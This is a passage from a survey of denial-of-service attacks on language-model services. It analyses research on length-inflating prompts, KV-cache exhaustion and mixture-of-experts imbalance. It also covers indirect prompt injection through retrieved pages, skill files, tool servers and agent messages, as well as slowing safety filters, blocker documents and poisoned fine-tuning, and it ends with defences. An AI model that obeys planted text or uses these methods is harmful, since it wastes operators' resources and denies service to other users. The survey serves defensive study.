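ReasoningBomb's best-known figure, 286.7, is the length of the output divided by the length of the attack's own prompt, so it isn't an amplification factor in this sense. By that measure, SimpleQA's factual questions score 36, because a 32-token question leads to more than a thousand tokens of reasoning and answer, and AIME problems score 97. AutoDoS scores 2.2 because its prompts are so long, although it drew ten times as many tokens as the SimpleQA questions did. Tang and colleagues report that the same attack increased latency more than 250-fold. AutoDoS therefore has a factor of about 2, 10 or more than 250, depending on the measure and the test.

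The summary of *ReasoningBomb* also combines results from two versions of the attack, giving 18,759 output tokens from one and an output-to-prompt ratio of 286.7 from the other. The first version had a ratio of 104. The second, which used the shortest puzzles, drew 17,096 tokens.

Dividing by the prompt's length makes sense for a classic reflection flood, where the attacker has to send every byte of the query and wants a large reply. It makes less sense here, because Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with a flat monthly subscription that limits the number of messages, so a longer prompt costs the attacker nothing extra. Their proof that the shortest effective prompt maximises the provider's cost doesn't hold in every case they consider. Its first step shows that a higher ratio means a higher cost if the prompt's length stays the same, but the next step changes the length. When the operator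 limits only the output, a longer prompt gives the model more to read without shortening the answer, so it costs the provider slightly more. The conclusion is sounder when prompt and answer share one limit, because a longer prompt then leaves less room for the answer.

Liu and colleagues also compare their attack with normal requests and report that it draws 6 to 7 times as many tokens. This is the better figure, but it too depends on the baseline, a plain average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench. The middle version of ReasoningBomb drew 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA alone, 4.4 times as many as SimpleBench, and 1.6 times as many as AIME.

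The load from an attack can also grow faster than its token count. To generate the next token for every user in a batch, the GPU reads the model's parameters once, but it also reads each conversation's own KV cache, which grows as the answer gets longer. If Qwen3-8B is serving 16 users, its 16.4 GB of parameters come to about 1 GB per user for each token. Ignoring the prompts, the cache adds an average of 0.07 GB per token over an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.5 GB per token over one of 20,000. The longer answer has 20 times as many tokens but needs about 45 times as much data from memory.

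Gu and colleagues conclude that results in this field are often impossible to compare, because some papers report tokens and others report seconds, joules or arithmetic operations. They also avoid calling these attacks the worst case, since most papers show that an input requires a lot of computation without showing that no other input requires more.

The useful baseline for an operator is the service's own traffic. A response of 18,759 tokens is 16 times the usual work if customers mostly ask short factual questions, but less than twice the usual work if they mostly give the model programming tasks that take 10,000 tokens each. The attacker's request occupies the GPU for just as long in both cases.

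## When one user's requests slow or stop everyone else's

A prompt that draws out a very long answer denies service to other people only if it makes them wait. Two research groups tested this on their own servers and got very different results. Li and colleagues report that ThinkTrap crippled a server with ten prompts a minute, a rate that many services allow a single account. Wang and colleagues found that even when 50 to 75% of requests were hostile, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Both results are believable because the servers were very different, and the effect on other users depends mostly on whether the server has memory to spare.

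### ThinkTrap's server tests

The server that Li and colleagues describe in most detail had four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a gaming model from 2018. It ran DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens. Each of roughly the first 40 prompts added about four minutes of computation. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had risen from 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out. The server partly recovered but stayed very slow, and memory use kept rising until the next crash.

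Ordinary users could probably have overloaded this server too. It still slowed down significantly when the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and it remained stable only with a cap of 128. Ten answers a minute come to 43 tokens a second at 256 tokens each and 21 at 128, so the server's limit seems to have been between the two. By comparison, the SGLang Team's servers each generated 22,300 tokens a second. The result mainly shows how slow the server was, though Li and colleagues take it as evidence that reasonable output caps don't stop the attack. Many ordinary answers are longer than 256 tokens, so ten people each asking one question a minute would have had much the same effect.

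The problem arose partly because the server used Transformers, a library intended mainly for research, whose standard text-generation function has no continuous batching. A university group might run a chatbot this way, but a commercial provider wouldn't.

The ThinkTrap paper's introduction mentions a more alarming test on a server with 16 Ascend processors, Huawei's equivalent of GPUs. Five prompts a minute reportedly made responses up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. The paper's evaluation describes a different Ascend server, so these figures are hard to assess.

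That other server had eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each and ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Huawei's own serving software. The server collapsed after dozens of hostile prompts sent at ten a minute, even with a filter that cut off repetitive answers. This test is better evidence because a company could plausibly run its own chatbot on such a machine.

The memory formula given earlier may explain why the server collapsed. A Llama model of this size has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128, so its KV cache needs about 328 kB per token. The parameters take up about 141 GB of the 512 GB, leaving room for about 1.1 million tokens, or 34 full-length answers if the limit was again 32,768 tokens each. The server would therefore have run out of memory after about as many prompts as the researchers report, however well its software handled batches.

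### What continuous batching protects

Wang and colleagues measured the 3 to 5.7% increase on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They ran Qwen3-8B on a single L40S card with 48 GB of memory, in batches of 16, and took the hostile prompts from LoopLLM, the attack that relies on repetition. Other users also waited about 5 milliseconds, or 7%, longer for each token.

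One would expect this small effect from continuous batching, because a long answer keeps one place in the batch while short requests pass through the others. Speed drops slightly because the GPU has to read the hostile conversations' large KV caches at every step.

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the delay that one hostile request can cause:

average extra wait ≤ time to read the hostile prompt / places in the batch

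If reading the prompt takes 100 milliseconds and the batch has 16 places, the extra wait is at most about 6 milliseconds. The length of the answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the paper concludes that longer answers alone do little harm to other users.

However, the formula assumes that the server has free memory and free places, and long answers use up both. Suppose that ordinary requests take 10 seconds each and arrive once a second, so they fill an average of 10 of the 16 places. An attacker then sends requests that take 200 seconds each. If one arrives every 40 seconds, they fill another 5 places, and the server can just keep up. If one arrives every 30 seconds, only one request in 31 is hostile, but the attack needs 6.7 places. That brings the total to 16.7, so the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

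The measured increase of 3 to 5.7% therefore applies to a server with spare capacity. A vLLM batch can hold hundreds of conversations, so a small card usually runs out of memory before the batch is full. The L40S has room for about 180,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B conversations, so 16 conversations would fill it only if they averaged more than 11,000 tokens each. With 200 conversations, an average of 900 tokens would fill it.

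### What happens when memory runs out

By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, vLLM admits none, even if a shorter request further back would fit. This is called head-of-line blocking, and it can leave people waiting while the GPU has processing time available.

Memory can also run out partway through answers, because they keep growing as the server generates them. The server then has to evict a request, and vLLM evicts the one it admitted most recently. It deletes that request's KV cache and puts the request back at the front of the queue. Once there is room, the server reprocesses the prompt and the text it had already generated before producing the next token. In the meantime, the user sees the answer stop mid-sentence. On a server that stays nearly full, this can happen to the same request several times.

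Reprocessing is faster than writing the answer the first time because the server can handle the old tokens together, as in prefill. But it takes GPU time away from everyone and produces nothing new. Wang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the computation needed for recovery, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. For a model like Qwen3-8B, the part that grows with the square exceeds the rest only beyond roughly 50,000 tokens, so for most conversations the computation is closer to proportional to length. It can still be thousands of times the work of writing the one token that caused the eviction.

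### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze. It first fills the KV cache with long answers, which blocks the queue. It then adds just enough load to keep the server evicting and recomputing. The attacker can estimate how full the server's memory is without seeing it.

The table shows other users' average time to first token on one L40S card running vLLM with its default settings. The number of evictions is in brackets. ExtendAttack is an older method that makes a reasoning model do tedious extra work before it answers.

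| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek's Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.08 s (0) |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.10 s (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s (1,104) | 3.46 s (3,414) | 1.07 s (89) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s (538) | 10.55 s (3,179) | 13.29 s (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze, ordinary-looking prompts | 11.05 s (618) | 97.83 s (1,367) | 5.31 s (1,098) |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s (524) | 104.50 s (1,380) | 16.08 s (506) |

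These results don't fit the paper's claim that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack alone made users of Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, wait about 80 times as long as normal. On DeepSeek's Llama model, it did more damage than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary-looking prompts. LoopLLM, the attack behind the 3 to 5.7% result, made the average wait on Qwen3-8B 12 times as long.

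The evictions explain most of the contradiction. Engorgio caused none and barely affected anyone's wait, while every attack in the table that caused evictions also caused long delays. Length attacks therefore harm other users only once memory runs out, and Fill and Squeeze mainly makes that happen more reliably. The number of evictions doesn't reliably predict how long people wait, though. On Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM caused more evictions than Fill and Squeeze but a much shorter average delay.

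The averages also don't show how much waits varied between users. On Qwen3-8B, Fill and Squeeze with ordinary-looking prompts raised the 99th-percentile wait, which only one request in a hundred exceeds, to 400 seconds. The average would reach 11 seconds if about 3% of users waited that long and everyone else waited the normal 0.15 seconds. So most users may have noticed no delay before their answer began, but tokens then arrived at about 5 a second instead of 29. On Gemma3-12B, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds and the average was 98, so most users probably had a long wait.

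The attack on Qwen3-8B, running on one card, took 180 requests and would have cost $0.75 at the token prices the researchers assume. The conditions favoured the attacker, because all users shared one pool of memory with no individual quota, and the server admitted requests strictly in order and didn't filter prompts.

### How far the result applies

When Wang and colleagues split the model across four L40S cards instead of two, delays fell sharply, and with eight cards the attack no longer worked. Eight cards have far more than eight times one card's room for conversations, because they share one copy of the parameters. By the same arithmetic as before, Qwen3-8B would have room for about 2.2 million tokens on eight cards, or 68 conversations of 32,768 tokens, compared with five on one card.

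But the researchers kept the strength of the attack fixed, so the test shows only that a bigger server needs a bigger attack. Filling 2.2 million tokens of memory once would cost about $3.35 at $1.50 per million tokens. The attacker would also have to keep dozens of long answers running at once, which account limits make harder. An operator with eight cards might instead run a separate copy of a small model on each, since one card can hold it, and each copy could then use only its own card's memory.

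Legitimate traffic can make the attack cheaper by taking up much of the memory that the attacker would otherwise have to fill. Using records of real demand, Wang and colleagues found that the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times.

The attack was much weaker against Llama-3.1-8B. Other users' time to first token was 0.14 seconds without an attack and 0.13 seconds with one, though the attack still caused 27 evictions and raised the time for each further token from 32 to 54 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to its maximum context of 8,192 tokens and its tendency to finish early. Meta designed Llama 3.1 for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the lower limit was probably a setting on the test server. If so, the result is better evidence that limiting length helps than that the model itself is resistant.

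Delays were mostly longer on SGLang, a rival to vLLM. Fill and Squeeze raised the average wait to 42 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 212 on Gemma3-12B. Among the older attacks, LoopLLM reached 267 seconds on Gemma3-12B, and Engorgio, which had no effect on that model under vLLM, reached 201. According to Wang and colleagues, SGLang reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request. About 44 requests could therefore reserve all the space on a card that holds 180,000 tokens before generating much output. This is meant to avoid evictions, but it lets an attacker block the queue sooner.

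*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that one customer can cause long delays for another on SGLang, even without hostile intent. In the study, one client sent requests at a modest, steady rate while another sent many more and asked for longer answers. The modest client waited about three and a half minutes for a first token, 66 times as long as the 3.2 seconds it waited on the researchers' own system. Like Wang's group, Bali and colleagues blame the order in which the server schedules work and the shared KV cache. With two existing schedulers designed to treat clients fairly, waits were still 28 and 32 times as long as on the researchers' system. Because the heavy client sent more requests as well as longer ones, the study doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

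Nobody has published a test of Fill and Squeeze against a commercial service. Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to check only whether an outsider could estimate memory use on a production system, without attacking it. Their estimates were right 87% of the time in the laboratory, 77% on one production server and 68% when a gateway spread requests over two. A large provider has many more servers, and an attacker usually can't choose which one handles a request. The attack is a serious threat to a company that runs a model on one or two cards, but its effect on a service the size of ChatGPT is unknown.

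### Uneven load in mixture-of-experts models

If a model has a mixture-of-experts design, an attacker can also delay other users without requesting long answers or filling the cache. In such models, including R1, a component called the router sends each token through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Operators often place the experts on different GPUs. At every layer, all the GPUs must finish before any can move on, so the whole group runs at the speed of the busiest one.

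During training, developers push the router to spread tokens evenly, but usually nothing enforces this once the model is in service. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that highly repetitive text sends nearly every token to the same few experts. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model from Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, two GPUs would do nearly all the expert work for such a text, and each would handle about four times an even share.

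The measured delays were smaller than that, because the experts do only part of the work and other users' text still spreads across them normally. Huang and colleagues ran several models on eight A800 GPUs and replaced some of the input with hostile text. The time to first token on Mixtral-8x7B rose by a factor of 1.61 when half of each batch was hostile and 2.48 when all of it was. A fully hostile batch also delays real users, who have to wait for it to finish. On OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, the factors were only 1.07 and 1.22.

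This attack became stronger as the number of GPUs increased. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fully hostile batch took 1.22 times as long as normal on 8 GPUs and 2.15 times as long on 32. Adding GPUs gave Wang's server more memory, but here it leaves each GPU with fewer experts, so the load can become more uneven. An operator who splits a model across more GPUs to gain speed may therefore make it more vulnerable to this attack.

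Huang and colleagues also sent 20,000-token prompts to commercial APIs that host such models. On Mixtral-8x7B, the first token took an average of 25.8 seconds to arrive for hostile prompts and 5.3 seconds for normal ones, a 4.9-fold slowdown. They published a more cautious figure of 3.06, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. These times measure only the delay to the attacker's own requests, and the researchers could not see whether other users were affected.

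Uneven load across experts may not explain all of that delay. Through the GPT-OSS-120B API, hostile prompts took 4.5 times as long as normal ones, but in the laboratory a fully hostile batch took only 1.22 times as long. The provider may have spread the model over more GPUs, or something else about repetitive prompts may have slowed them.

An attacker would also need to send a great deal of text to affect a large service. To make up half of every batch, the attacker would have to send as much input as all other users combined. DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. Matching that would cost about $304,000 at the price Wang's group assumes, $0.50 per million input tokens. Slowing a few batches, or a small provider, would cost far less.

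### Single requests that crash the server

Some attacks need almost no computation because they exploit a bug in the serving software. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes such a bug in vLLM from January 2026. With certain models that accept images, a single specially made image crashed the engine, the process that runs the model for all users.

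OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* describes another vLLM flaw, affecting models that handle images, that an attacker could trigger with one text request without logging in. On some installations, the affected process shut down, and the service had less capacity until someone restarted it by hand. A third flaw, listed in the security tracker for NixOS, a version of Linux, let a logged-in user put an unlimited number of prompts in one request. That request could use up the server's memory and its places for other requests, but a rate limit based on the number of requests would have counted it as only one.

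The developers have fixed all three bugs, but servers without the fixes are still vulnerable. On those servers, such a bug can do more damage than a long prompt. If a server takes five minutes to restart and reload its model, an attacker could keep it down by sending one request every five minutes.

A single request can crash several copies of a model, even though large operators run many copies so that losing one should matter less. If a request crashes one copy and gets no reply, the user's program or the operator's own gateway may automatically send it again, crashing another copy. Engineers call such a request a query of death. A customer can send one by accident if their input triggers the bug.

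### From one slow stage to a slow service

A request passes through several stages, and an attack often slows down only one of them. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect on the whole:

overall slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

If an attack makes one stage of a request take *A* times as long, and that stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time, the whole request takes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long. Suppose a chatbot normally takes 4 seconds to finish an answer, including 0.2 seconds (5%) for its safety filter. If an attack makes the filter take 20 times as long, the whole request takes 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95 times as long, or 7.8 seconds. If the attack instead slows decoding by the same factor, and decoding normally takes 80% of the time, the request takes 16.2 times as long, or about 65 seconds.

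By the same formula, if the application gives up after 10 seconds, an attack would have to make the filter more than 31 times slower before any request timed out. Making decoding 2.9 times slower would be enough.

The difference can be large in practice. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a self-driving car's camera system that made object tracking 454 times slower on average, but the whole system only 28 times slower. By the formula, tracking normally took about 6% of the total time.

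The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack affects only one of them, which isn't always true. In the Mixtral-8x7B test, when half of each batch was hostile, the expert computation took 2.01 times as long as normal and the first token took 1.61 times as long. By the formula, the expert computation would then make up 60% of the normal time to first token. With fully hostile batches, the factors were 2.68 and 2.48, which would make it 88%. The experts' share of the normal time can't depend on the attack, so something besides the expert computation must also have changed.

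The formula also describes a single request in isolation. On a shared service, other people's requests wait in a queue, and their delay can grow by a larger factor than the work does. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that raised demand on a cloud service by a factor of only 2.16. With the service then close to capacity, the 99th percentile of other users' response times rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how irregularly requests arrived.

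The queueing formula for floods gives similar results. If a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 40, a 2.16-fold increase in requests makes its average response 4.4 times slower. If it normally receives 45, the same increase makes it about 20 times slower.

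## Attacks through documents, tools and safety filters

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sends requests to the service. But many AI applications also read web pages, files, e-mails and the output of other programs. An attacker who can write some of that material can plant text in it and wait for an ordinary user's request to bring it in. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no account and pays for no tokens, and any rate limit falls on innocent users. The attacker has less control over the load, though, because it depends on how many people ask something that leads to the planted text.

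### Decoy problems in retrieved text

A chatbot with web search typically uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put decoy problems into such passages. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning, which users usually can't see, then answers the real question, so the user notices at most a delay.

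Sudoku puzzles make better decoys than some problems that people find harder. Across three reasoning models, Sudoku puzzles drew an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad drew 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because they backtrack whenever a check fails.

The tests covered nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The best-known result is for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The attack increased its reasoning 46-fold, from about 160 tokens to 7,440, and every answer was still correct. On FreshQA, another set of factual questions, o1 produced nearly as many tokens under attack (7,150), but the increase was only 13-fold because it normally produced 570.

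Accuracy fell more on harder questions. On 50 murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped from 80% to 66%, a difference of only seven answers. On the same mysteries, the decoy only raised DeepSeek R1's reasoning from 380 tokens to 710.

Decoys tailored to a particular page worked better, and raised GPT-5's reasoning from 560 tokens to about 15,500. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, a page used in 1,000 such answers a day would add about $150 to the application's daily bill. That might hurt a small company but not a large provider. The person asking would suffer more, because if the model writes 100 tokens a second, the answer starts two and a half minutes late.

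Newer models have not become resistant. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 each used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack. The same general-purpose decoy raised this to 2,180 for o3-mini and 3,610 for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote 3,900 tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. The decoys worked best in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Agents used 4.3 times as many reasoning tokens in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times as many in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 times as many in the open-source OpenCode, and every program they wrote still passed its tests. Reasoning tokens understate the effect on Claude Code, whose other output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545 because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy. *OTora*, a 2026 paper on agents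 that shop, handle e-mail or operate a computer, reports up to 10 times as many reasoning tokens on models such as GPT-OSS-120B, with nearly normal accuracy.

### Getting the document retrieved

In the question-answering tests, Kumar and colleagues placed the decoys in the text that the model would read. *CODE* (2026), a paper on a similar attack, objects that this skips the retrieval step. Liu, Ning and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ReasoningBomb) included that step in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), adapting two OverThink methods for a system that had to find the documents itself. Their results support the objection, since the system retrieved at most 3% of the attack documents on two of three question sets. On the third, it retrieved 42% for one method and 14% for the other.

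The RA-ICA attack uses a language model to write a separate document for each target question. The model is trained with reinforcement learning to write documents that the search will find and that will lengthen the answer. The attacker has to get the document into the collection, query the system, and see its sources and token counts. The most effective documents contradicted the genuine sources, so the victim's model used tokens resolving the conflict.

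The table shows results for these documents on 100 questions. Percentages are shares of all attempts, and the token multiple is an average that counts unretrieved documents as no increase.

| Model | Retrieved | Retrieved, answer still correct | Retrieved, no visible sign of manipulation | Tokens compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 92% | 77% | 57% | 2.5× |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 64% | 21% | 13.1× |
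| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 58% | 43% | 2.2× |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86% | 44% | 29% | 1.9× |

GPT-5 is an outlier. The attack on it was also conspicuous, as about three-quarters of the retrieved documents left visible traces in the output. The paper's abstract lists a success rate above 90% and undamaged answers alongside the 13-fold increase, but the GPT-5 result has neither. A subtler version of the attack left far fewer traces and still multiplied GPT-5's tokens by 7.6, but it multiplied the other three models' tokens by no more than 1.2.

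These tests used fixed collections of documents. On the open web, an attacker's page would also have to outrank all other pages on the subject. Each malicious document targets only one question.

### Tools that keep asking for more

Agents do much of their work by calling tools, which are programs that perform tasks such as searching a database or booking a flight. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone run a tool server. The server supplies written descriptions of its tools that the model uses to decide what to do.

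Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tool descriptions and server messages without changing the tools' names or final results. The altered server reported that the job was unfinished and requested more long-winded calls before releasing the real result.

This gets around the usual limit on answer length, which applies to each model call rather than to the whole task. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per call, ten calls could in principle produce 163,840 tokens.

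The researchers tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mistral Large, in a simulated agent on two sets of simple tool tasks. Under attack, the average query drew between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens, depending on the model. The widely quoted 658-fold increase is for Mistral Large, whose output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase was 66-fold, for ByteDance's Seed-32B, which wrote 1,298 tokens normally and 85,037 under attack. The abstract describes the 658-fold increase as a rise in cost, but the figure counts only output tokens, and a real bill would also include input tokens.

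In 76 to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the tasks, the attack worked and the user still got a correct result. An operator who checks only final answers would see little wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the harm to other users. On a server with eight H200 GPUs running 25 agent queries at once, peak use of the KV cache rose from under 1% to between 35 and 74%. An ordinary workload on the same server lost 35 to 66% of its throughput, even though the cache never filled up. But all 25 queries apparently went through altered tools, so the test represents a server where every agent is under attack.

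The attacker has to control a tool server that people have connected to their agents, either by publishing an attractive tool or by impersonating a trusted one. This is difficult, and an attacker who manages it may well find stealing data more profitable than denying service.

### Agents that set each other off

When agents exchange messages, one planted text can keep several of them busy. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message with no stopping condition. Agents keep passing it on, and it gives each recipient more to process. The attacker only has to get an agent to read the text.

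Liang and four colleagues tested the idea on three coding agents and three personal agents similar to OpenClaw, using 12 models. The personal agents keep a memory between tasks and can run programs on the user's computer. One injected text made a single agent issue up to 51 times as many calls as normal. When several agents were poisoned, the 95th-percentile delay, which one request in 20 exceeds, rose by a factor of up to 229.

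By the queueing formula given earlier, that would take only about two and a half times the normal load, rather than 229 times, on a server that usually runs at 40% of capacity. The same effect probably explains why the damage grew faster than the number of poisoned agents.

This turns agents into something like a botnet, except that the traffic comes from real customers with valid accounts, so the provider can't simply block its source. These figures don't show that a single message can paralyse AI infrastructure, the possibility raised in the preprint's title. The message would have to spread very widely, because one agent making 51 times its usual number of calls adds very little traffic to a service with millions of users, and many agents would reach their account's rate limit before making that many.

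Agents can also block each other with little computation. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on CrewAI, a framework in which agents delegate tasks to one another. An agent had to read reviews before buying a product, and two pages the attacker controlled led the agents to delegate the same problem back and forth. A delegation counts as complete only when the other agent replies, so the run ended in an error. The user's purchase didn't go through, but nobody else was affected.

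*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which outsiders could edit an agent's rules document. The corrupted rules led the agent to try to shut down other agents and remove users.

### When the safety filter is the bottleneck

Many agents submit each proposed action to a safety filter before carrying it out. Some filters are language models that reason about the action, and Codex and Claude Code use such filters to approve actions automatically. The filter usually receives what the agent has read, including any text an attacker has planted.

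Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one that studied tools, found in *From Shield to Target* that planted text resembling a safety assessment makes the filter extend its analysis. They developed the texts on one small downloadable filter, then tried them unchanged on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The filters wrote 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. Six older attacks increased output to at most 1.2 times the normal amount, because filters tend to inspect a decoy puzzle without solving it.

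In complete agent systems, the largest delays were 18 times normal for an agent that operates a desktop computer, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of cooperating agents. A typical user would probably wait less than these peaks.

The planted text can also delay agents that never read it, if they share the filter with agents that do. Suppose a filter checks ten actions at once and normally takes a second for each. If the planted text stretches a check to a minute, ten agents that read it can occupy the whole filter while all the others wait. A single agent couldn't fill the filter, because it waits for a verdict before it proposes another action, unless it gives up and resubmits while the old check is still running. Zhou and colleagues write that one poisoned document can starve the other agents of access to the filter, which is plausible if many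 agents read the document or the filter can run only a few checks at once.

An operator that cuts off long checks must either let unchecked actions through, which allows an attacker to get past the filter by making it slow, or block them, which stops legitimate work. Using a more capable model doesn't necessarily help, since some more capable models reasoned for even longer because they followed the planted structure more closely.

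### Content that makes a system refuse

An attacker can also deny service by making a system reject legitimate requests. A refusal is usually shorter than a normal answer and takes less computation, so an operator who watches only GPU load would miss the attack.

*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single "blocker" document in a retrieval collection can make a system refuse to answer a particular question. The attack worked on systems built on several different models. The attacker must be able to add the document to the collection. One version of the method also requires querying the target repeatedly, and it produces documents that are easy to detect. Each document blocks one question and its paraphrases, and it is not yet known whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

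*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes an attack that causes false positives, making a safety filter reject harmless requests as dangerous. The attacker inserts text that triggers the filter into a user's prompts. This requires tampering with the user's software or settings, which is much harder than publishing a web page. The researchers tested the attack on local computers.

The same paper also describes triggering refusals by poisoning the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Poisoned data can make a model write too much as well. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) added a single malicious example to the fine-tuning data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for less than $1. The resulting models repeated themselves up to the limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before.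 The attack affects only the fine-tuned copy, so the victim would be a company that trains on data from outsiders without checking it.

### What has turned up on real websites

People do plant text of this kind, though in much cruder forms. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, and found a site that directs AI readers to a page of endless text, possibly to waste their resources or make them time out. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages that tell a model to repeat a nonsense word thousands of times. It also lists triggering safety filters as a way to stop assistants from processing a page.

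Some of these site owners probably just want to keep AI systems off their sites. Google classes the endless page as an attempt to deter AI agents, not as a malicious injection. Injections it classes as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and destruction, so the rise is weak evidence about denial of service.

Neither company reports that such a page slowed or stopped a service. Google's search of the archive would probably have missed subtler attacks, because it started with well-known phrases and the archive contains little social media.

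No public report appears to describe a real attack that used a token-wasting tool server, a loop among agents, an overloaded safety filter or poisoned fine-tuning data. Victims might not recognise such an attack, because when the answers are still correct, a slow agent or a large bill looks much like the ordinary result of a model reasoning too much.

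## Defences and what they cost

An operator can stop a hostile request at several points between the user's browser and the finished answer. Stopping it early saves the most computation, but at that stage the operator knows very little about the request. At the network edge, the operator can't tell whether a prompt will produce 200 tokens or 30,000, and by the time it can, the GPU has done the work. Defences therefore rely partly on guesses, and wrong guesses harm legitimate users.

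### Filters and identity checks

Edge companies drop malformed packets, replies to queries nobody sent, and traffic from known botnets. This filtering works well against network floods and fairly well against crude application-layer floods, but it does little against latency attacks and nothing against text planted in a web page. It can also block legitimate users who share an IP address with someone suspicious, as users of VPNs, mobile networks and university networks often do. Programs that call an API can be blocked too, because no human is there to solve a CAPTCHA.

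Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. If confirming a phone number adds a dollar to the price of each account, the roughly 3,000 accounts needed to occupy a fleet the size of DeepSeek's would cost another $3,000. A check doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed it. It also turns away people who have no payment card or won't give a phone number, and a service that requires a check can't let people try its chatbot anonymously.

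### Request limits and token limits

Suppose a service limits each account to ten requests a minute, and two accounts each send ten. The account that gets 200-token answers uses 2,000 tokens a minute, while the one that gets 30,000-token answers uses 300,000, 150 times as many, without breaking the limit.

The two accounts differ just as much in memory use. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a short answer takes four seconds, so the first account has less than one answer running on average. A long answer takes ten minutes, so the second account builds up to 100 running at once. If these answers are half finished on average, they hold 1.5 million tokens in the KV cache, over eight times what fits on the 48 GB card in the Fill and Squeeze tests.

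Large providers tend to limit tokens as well as requests. In 2025 Anthropic's API had separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, while OpenAI's had limits on requests and total tokens. Both companies raised the limits for customers who spent more.

A token limit is harder to enforce than a request limit because the server doesn't know an answer's length in advance. If the operator counts every request as the maximum length, customers who want short answers reach the limit too soon. If the operator counts tokens only as the model writes them, an account with a limit of 100,000 a minute can start ten 30,000-token answers before the count reaches the limit. Capping the number of answers an account can have running at once prevents most of this overrun.

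Fixed limits also waste hardware, because they apply even when nobody else wants the GPU. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, measured this by replaying ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. A small server processed 777 tokens a second with no limit, but only 340 when each client was limited to five requests a minute. A limit of 30 brought the rate back to 747, but heavy clients then delayed everyone again. The "clients" were 27 models on the site, each standing in for a user, so the exact figures depend on an artificial mix of traffic, although the trade-off between wasted capacity and delays does not.

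### Fair queueing by tokens served

Sheng and colleagues propose to leave requests unrestricted and change the order in which the server admits them. Their Virtual Token Counter (VTC) adapts fair queueing, which network routers have long used to share a link, to continuous batching. It works like this:

1. Every client has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When the batch has room, the server picks the waiting client with the lowest counter and admits that client's oldest request.
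3. It immediately adds the prompt's tokens to the counter, with a weight of 1 in the tests.
4. After each decode step, it adds the new output tokens, with a weight of 2 because they cost more to produce.
5. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a new request, the server raises its counter to at least the lowest among the clients already waiting. Nobody can save up credit by staying away and then spend it all at once.

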